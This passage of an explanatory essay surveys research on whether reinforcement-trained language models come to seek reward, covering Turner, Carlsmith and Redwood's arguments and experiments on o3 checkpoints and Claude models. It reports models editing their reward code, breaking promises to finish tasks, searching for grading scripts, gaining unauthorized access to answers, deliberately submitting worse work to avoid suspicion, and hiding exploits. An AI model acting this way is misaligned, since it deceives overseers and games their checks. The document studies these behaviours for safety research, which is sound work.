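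A reader of Ringer's post had a similar worry. By the time developers fine-tune a pretrained model on human feedback, it can already tell obvious lies from ones that are hard to detect, so the training may only teach it to prefer the second kind. The reader suggested starting some of this training much earlier, to shape the model's values before its abilities. Someone else replied that a very early model writes gibberish, which people can't compare for honesty.

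Turner has since conceded the point about pretraining. Under his old comparison with the blue wall, he now notes that in 2022 he didn't understand how pretraining could put thoughts about reward into the early stages of reinforcement learning, and that RLHF may well reinforce them. In a later essay on his website, TurnTrout, he says he no longer endorses the argument that systems cannot start to seek reward early because they don't yet know about it. He gives three reasons why he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022:

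- Models may have learned from their training text that smart AIs always try to get reward, and then act accordingly because they take themselves to be smart AIs.
- It seems easier than he had thought to give a model a chosen priority, including reward, perhaps just by telling it to pursue reward.
- Models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so the updates can strengthen behavior that seeks it.

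He still maintains that reward isn't a trained agent's target merely by definition, and that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals. These are claims about what the words and the mathematics mean, and he says they would hold even if training did produce a reward optimizer. He also still predicts that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't *primarily* optimize reward, at least unless someone deliberately makes them. He distinguishes this from specification gaming, such as a model that writes the expected test answers directly into its code. In his view, such a model has found an unintended way to score well, which doesn't show that it values the score.

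### Turner's test for being wrong

The TurnTrout essay states what would refute the prediction. A published result would have to show a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

- When it has a clear choice between a higher reward signal without the task done and the task done without a higher signal, it chooses the signal more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
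- The behavior came from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximize reward or from demonstrations of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

Refuting the separate prediction about the cause would also require evidence that the system wasn't just imitating stories about misaligned AI. For instance, researchers could repeat the result with a model that had never read about AI, or show that the result persists after they remove the model's stereotypes about AIs behaving badly.

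Turner's prediction can be checked because he gives a number and conditions, but the test is narrower than his definition of a reward optimizer, which only requires that an agent reliably prefer reward to the task. Suppose a coding model always works out which programs the tests will accept and submits the one that is easiest to produce, whether or not it does what the user asked. If the tests run unmodified, the model has neither tampered with the signal nor clearly deceived anyone. It could meet the definition without contradicting Turner's prediction. Turner says that reward optimization includes choosing actions because they maximize reward, even without tampering, and that nobody knows how to test for this reliably.

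### Which reward a policy might want

So far, "wanting reward" has covered several goals. The trash robot might want the person's approval, the 1 in the log, the advantage that the training algorithm computes from that 1, or the developers' decision to keep its weights. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might behave well in training to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) uses *reward process* for the chain that begins with observing the behavior and ends with the update. He points out that in training, doing well on one part of this process nearly always means doing well on the others, so training alone may not determine which part a model cares about.

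The differences would show if an imaginary, much more capable trash robot had the chance to interfere:

| What the robot wants | What it might do |
|---|---|
| trash in the bin | ignore the training computer and collect cans |
| the person's approval | hide cans under the sofa so that the room looks clean |
| a high number in the log | write a 1 into the log, even if the person is unhappy |
| a high number in the update | change the advantage directly, even if the log still shows 0 |
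| to have its current weights selected | do whatever makes developers keep them, even if it loses reward |

All the robots would earn a high reward in training, but only the one that wants trash in the bin has the goal its designers intended.

Carlsmith describes a model as *training-gaming* when it understands its training process and deliberately aims to do well by some part of it. He separates the part the model aims at from its reason for doing so. Training-gaming is *terminal* if the model wants to do well as an end in itself, as an employee might want good performance reviews for their own sake. It is *instrumental* if the model wants something else that doing well would bring, as an employee might want good reviews to get a raise. A *schemer*, in his terms, games training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. The captive of the aliens is also an instrumental case,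 because the captive wanted the training to end.

Like Turner and Ringer, Carlsmith says the structure of reinforcement learning doesn't settle whether a goal-directed model will have reward as its goal. He still thinks it's natural to take the hypothesis seriously, because a model that understands its situation and aims at something close to reward will behave in highly rewarded ways. A model with another goal, such as satisfying its curiosity, will sometimes get less reward, and trainers can look for those situations and penalize the model in them.

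Carlsmith also distinguishes among models that care about reward in some sense. A model trained in 2023 might want to act in ways the 2023 grader would have approved of, even after its developers have replaced that grader. Another might want approval from whatever grader is currently in use, which gives it much more reason to interfere with the choice of grader. Carlsmith thinks the second kind is more likely, since continued training would penalize a model that went on satisfying an outdated grader. He calls the subject extremely messy and asks for experiments.

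The AI safety organization Redwood Research widens the list. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* builds on what it calls the behavioral selection model, which ranks possible motivations by how well the resulting behavior survives training and the developers' later choices. It describes three families that do about equally well:

- *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something that leads almost directly to selection, such as reward.
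- Schemers want something that selection would let them achieve later.
- Other models have a mixture of more ordinary drives that happen to add up to highly selected behavior.

All three behave almost identically in training, so other factors must determine which one emerges. The post argues that fitness-seekers have an advantage over schemers, because a schemer has to keep reasoning that reward will serve its real goal. Training doesn't require this extra step, so it may disappear. The argument is plausible, but it barely covers the mixture of ordinary drives, which is the outcome closest to what Turner expects.

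Details of the training algorithm affect which of these goals it would favor most. Because of PPO's clip, raising the return beyond a certain point has no further effect. A policy that took large risks for enormous returns would then be selected less strongly than one that aimed directly at becoming more probable. Under GRPO, an answer's advantage rises if others in its group fail. If one of two correct answers in a group of four could make the other fail, its advantage would rise from 1 to 1.73. Redwood also lists agents that want more reward than their rivals as a possibility. The algorithm's multiplier may thus favor a goal that nobody would ordinarily call wanting reward.

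*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, a post mainly by a researcher who goes by Anders, contrasts a model that wants reward only in the current episode with one that wants it for every copy of itself. Pretraining may favor the broader goal, because people usually write about an AI under a single name, as though all its copies were one individual.

Reinforcement learning may then narrow the range of reward a model cares about. Suppose developers train a model to confess in a separate episode whether it cheated in an earlier one. A model that cares about all its copies might hide the cheating so that it keeps working, and would lose reward for the dishonest confession. A model that cares only about the confession episode would confess. If a near-future model does seek reward, the post tentatively estimates a 55% chance that it would care only about the current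 episode, a 25% chance that it would care about reward beyond the episode and hide this to protect its goal from training, and a 20% chance that it would care about reward beyond the episode without hiding it. These are personal estimates, and they would shift if developers began to train many copies together.

What a model wants also determines which tests could detect it. Carlsmith and Redwood both discuss *honest tests*, in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward and watch what it does. A model that wants reward on the current episode should accept if it believes the offer, even if it knows that the developers will retrain it afterwards. A model that wants its weights to survive should decline and continue the task, and so should a model that simply wants to do the task.

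## Evidence on whether trained models seek reward

Turner and Christiano disagree partly about which policies gradient descent finds in practice, and experiments can help answer that question. A policy that aims at completing the task and one that aims at getting reward usually behave alike in training, so an experiment has to create a situation in which they would act differently.

### An agent that ran past the coin

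In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for collecting a coin, which is at the right end by default. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels with PPO and then moved the coin. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they ran to the end of the level and mostly ignored the coin.

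Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and got the same result. They also found that placing the training coins at random positions in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere.

In the default levels, running right and going to the coin earn the same reward, so the updates can't favor one over the other. The agent learned a stand-in for the goal. An agent that sought reward and knew that coins produce it would have gone to the coin, so this one had not learned to seek reward. It also lost reward by running past the coin, so this isn't specification gaming either.

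Success rates alone can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later test of the same kind, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, and a baseline agent built for comparison got it in 55.50%. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters rather than from having partly learned to look for coins.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic and found that it had learned something different from the actor. It assigned the highest value when the player was touching a wall, presumably because the reward in training came at the wall at the end of the level. The actor ran past that wall whenever it could. If it had followed the critic's predictions, it would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it.

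So the system included a network trained to predict reward, and the policy still didn't pursue the outcomes for which that network predicted high reward. This counts against assuming that a policy adopts its critic's predictions as a goal. It is only weak evidence about language models, though, because a small network whose only input is game screens probably has no concept of reward to pursue.

### A chance to edit the reward code

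In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a language model a much more direct opportunity to seek reward. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with mild cases such as telling users what they want to hear. They then tested whether it would rewrite the code that computed its own reward. It did so very rarely: Turner puts the count at 8 in about 33,000 trials, and the rate was well below 1% by any method of counting.

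Turner takes this as support for his prediction that trained systems won't primarily optimize reward, since the model could know how its reward was produced and almost always left the reward code alone. But the experiment only tests for tampering, so it can't distinguish a model that chooses every answer to score well with its grader from one that disregards the grader, as long as neither changes the reward code.

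The few cases of tampering are also hard to interpret. Training had rewarded a series of shortcuts, so the model may have treated the reward code as another file to edit. That would extend specification gaming and wouldn't require the model to value the reward itself.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research developed a test for reward-seeking that doesn't depend on tampering. They describe it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) and in a shorter version, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has a concept of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. The term grader includes the reward model in training, the scorer of an evaluation and a monitor that watches the model in use.

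This definition concerns what the model knows, or at least believes, about reward. The model never receives its score, but it has beliefs about what determines the score, and the researchers change those beliefs to see whether its behavior changes accordingly.

To change a model's beliefs, Højmark and colleagues used *synthetic document finetuning*, which continues the model's ordinary next-word training on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that all take the same false fact for granted. They used about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, for each belief. The documents describe only what the grader and other parties prefer, never how AI models respond, so the model can't simply imitate behavior it has read about. Stating the false fact in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may not believe it, or may recognize a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

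The researchers' first attempts, with one belief at a time, failed. For example, they taught a model that EU law required list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. Earlier training had made this model eager to please OpenAI's leadership, and it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that only cares about users might guess that users like whatever the grader rewards.

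To rule this out, the researchers put the grader in conflict with someone else. They train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and a second copy on documents in which the preferences are reversed. Let *G* be the grader, *D* the other party, *f* a feature such as comprehensions, and ¬*f* its opposite. If *R* is the rate at which a copy's code has the feature, then

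$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

If the first copy writes comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap would be 0 for a model that ignored both the grader and the users, and negative for one that followed the users.

Many of the results instead use log-odds, replacing each rate *R* with log(*R*/(1 − *R*)) before subtracting. This scale gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%, where a rate has little room to move. A rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.41, and a rise from 98% to 99% as 0.70.

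The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation, which served as a control. The tests covered comprehensions, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. None of these choices makes code more correct, so the model has little reason to pick one option over another except that someone prefers it.

### Checks on models with known preferences

A measurement like this could easily favor the grader regardless of the model's goals, for example because the documents about the grader are more convincing. The researchers therefore trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favored the party that each version was trained to please. In the version trained to please the grader, the gap in favor of the grader over users was 81 points for comprehensions.

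On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b had favored the grader more, so the training moved the model in the intended direction. The method therefore seems more reliable for comparing a model before and after training than for deciding whether one model favors its grader overall.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to *reward-hack*, which here meant changing the test files to get code accepted. The table shows the average grader gap, in percentage points, for comprehensions on the short Python tasks.

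| Model | Original | After training to reward-hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

This result is the study's best evidence for distinguishing reward-seeking from specification gaming. A model can learn a narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without taking a grader into account. We would not expect such a model to switch from loops to comprehensions when its beliefs about the grader change. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest that training had also taught them something more general about satisfying graders.

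Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, changed less, which matches Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the training less thoroughly. It is also unclear how a Kimi model interprets documents about OpenAI's leadership. The training had rewarded both models for cheating on tests, so the result doesn't show that ordinary reinforcement learning has the same effect.

### The trend during o3's training

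To study that question, Højmark and colleagues used a training run of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They took four *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved at different points in the run, and made 36 finetuned copies of each, one for every combination of feature, pair of parties and direction. Each copy took 14 coding tests. Ten set the coding task in a morally loaded situation, such as pressure to falsify a compliance report, but only code style counted toward the gap.

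The average gap between the grader and each of the three other parties grew in the grader's favor from the early to the late checkpoint. The table shows the estimated probability that each gap grew, averaged over the 14 tests.

| Pairing | Probability that the gap grew |
|---|---|
| grader and users | 1.000 |
| grader and OpenAI leadership | 1.000 |
| grader and EU law | 1.000 |
| users and EU law | 0.980 |
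| OpenAI leadership and EU law | 0.835 |
| users and OpenAI leadership | 0.623 |

The gap between users and EU law probably grew too, but the gaps in pairings without the grader changed little. If the late checkpoint had simply become better at following whatever party its documents described, these gaps should have grown more.

The probabilities of 1.000 overstate the certainty because they account for the limited number of answers but not for variation between training runs. Each finetuned copy comes from a single run, and another run could give a different result. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates varied by 4 to 6 points. The true variation may be larger, because the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. Averaging over many copies should cancel much of this noise, so the noise probably doesn't explain the whole trend.

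The rise was clear on the short Python tasks and on a test about broken promises, but uncertain on a set of practical programming exercises. On a test with ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

One alternative explanation is that the late checkpoint recalls the documents more often. On the ten morally loaded tests, the documents' content appeared in about 1% of the early checkpoint's answers with the longest reasoning and about 11% of the late checkpoint's. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The average grader gaps still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997. But at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any test met this condition, so the comparison rests on a small and possibly unusual sample.

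The models may have followed the grader's preferences because they didn't recall anyone else's. On the four original tests, their written reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's, which hardly came up. In one published example, the late checkpoint recalls that the grader likes single quotes, doesn't recall that OpenAI's leadership wants double quotes, and uses single quotes. This is reward-seeking as the study defines it, but the model isn't knowingly siding with the grader against its developers. The analysis of correct recall doesn't rule out this explanation, because it accepts answers that recall only one side. However, a model can act on beliefs it doesn't write down, and reinforcement learning may be why the grader comes to mind first.

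### Promises that depend on the grader

Because quotation marks are harmless, Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In the new documents, an AI can't finish a task without breaking a rule, so it can either break the rule secretly or admit that it failed. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other learned the reverse.

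Both copies then got a coding task that required a restricted tool. To get the access rights they needed, they had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The table shows how often they promised and then used it anyway, in about 300 attempts per copy.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

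The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. When the grader rewarded honesty, the checkpoint mostly kept its promise, even though the documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. A model with a fixed habit of finishing tasks by any means would have broken its promise about equally often in both conditions.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finished tasks, so it may have assumed from the start that finishing would be rewarded. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either set of documents than before. The researchers suspect that so much text about promises and honesty made any model more likely to keep its promises.

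In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late checkpoint's reasoning includes both sides of the conflict: the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, but the grader runs unit tests and would fail an honest refusal. The checkpoint then makes the promise and breaks it. So the conflict is sometimes explicit, but we can't tell how often from a selected transcript.

A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, gave similar results. However, the promise test closely resembles the situations in the documents, and both tests used the same finetuned copies. The findings are also limited to checkpoints without safety training, so the released o3 could behave differently.

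### When the conflict is in the prompt

The researchers also tried the easier method of stating the preferences in the prompt. Both o3 checkpoints shifted toward the grader wherever the statement appeared, but the shift didn't consistently grow during training. When the statement was in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users rose from 56 to 69 points, while the gap between the grader and OpenAI's leadership fell from 50 to 48. When it was in the higher-priority developer or system instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. Five other tests of this sort also showed no consistent order between the checkpoints.

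Højmark and colleagues think the most likely reason is *metagaming*. Two of them, Schoen and Nitishinskaya, defined this in an earlier post as "reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside of the narrative of the scenario", and found that it increased over the same o3 run. A model that treats the task as a possible test may deliberately choose against the stated grader. In one case, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, raised the possibility that the grader's preference was a trap. Adding one line that named the task "subtle_bug" changed GPT-5.5's grader gaps from +19 and +40 points to −9 and −5.

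Metagaming and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model may reason at length about its grader and then ignore what the grader rewards. Another may treat everything in the prompt as true, including a statement about the grader, and do what the grader rewards without reasoning about anything outside the scenario.

The study's comparison of the two methods is partly circular, because one of its reasons for distrusting the results from prompts is that they don't show the expected rise. It also has independent reasons, such as the test-aware reasoning and the late checkpoint's weaker performance on a standard test of following instructions, which would shrink its gaps regardless of its goals. But the researchers acknowledge that they would expect flat results whether metagaming hid a real rise or there was no rise. The evidence for the trend therefore comes mostly from the finetuned copies.

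The prompt tests are more useful for showing that reward-seeking occurs at all. On tests designed to bring it out, the two checkpoints reasoned about graders in about 30% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in about 40%. When they could run commands, they searched for grading scripts or similar files in a quarter to a third of attempts. In an example that the shorter version highlights, a user asks the late checkpoint for a random odd number, and it answers 4 after seeing a stray block of data that describes a grader rewarding even numbers.

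### Signs of grader awareness in Claude models

Anthropic has looked for similar signs in its models, and Højmark and colleagues summarize the results from its *system cards*, the reports developers publish about a model's testing. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A monitor that reads the model's activations also detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

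The system card for Claude Fable 5 gives causal evidence. Linear probes showed that the model represented easily exploited training environments differently from the others, and this difference grew during training. Anthropic then *steered* the model by altering its activations along a chosen direction while it ran. Steering it away from awareness of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training.

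This is stronger evidence than the earlier finding of neurons that predict a model's success, because the activations concern the grader specifically and changing them affects the model's behavior. But Anthropic interprets most of this awareness of grading as a passive belief that someone will grade the answer. Steering mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. The representations were also less active in ordinary use than in training.

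The steering results show that the model's knowledge of its grader affects some rewarded habits, but they don't establish that high reward is its main goal. Similarly, a student who knows that an essay will be graded may write it a little differently and still care mostly about the subject.

Other cases show models acting on the scoring process. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The evaluation organization METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. Both are clear cases of specification gaming. The Claude model also accepted a lower score to avoid suspicion, which a model seeking only the highest score would not do unless it expected to lose more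 by being caught.

### What the gap leaves open about motives

A large grader gap could come from either a terminal or an instrumental motive, in Carlsmith's terms. Højmark and colleagues include both in their definition and don't try to distinguish them, since either would lead a model to follow the grader as long as the grader was monitoring it.

The models may also be deferring to OpenAI. The documents describe the grader as OpenAI's own, and some early versions of the models trained to please users gave it priority because they ranked OpenAI above users. A model that reasons this way may take the grader as the best evidence of what the company really wants. This is less likely when the grader is set against OpenAI's leadership, but a model could still trust the company's scoring code more than its executives' opinions about quotation marks.

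The model in the study doesn't meet Turner's test for a reward optimizer either. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, above his 70% threshold, but it did so to finish the coding task. It didn't give up the task for a higher reward, and it didn't try to change the score or deceive the grader. The model came closer when asked for an odd number, since it failed the user to satisfy a supposed grader, but it still only gave the answer it expected to score well.
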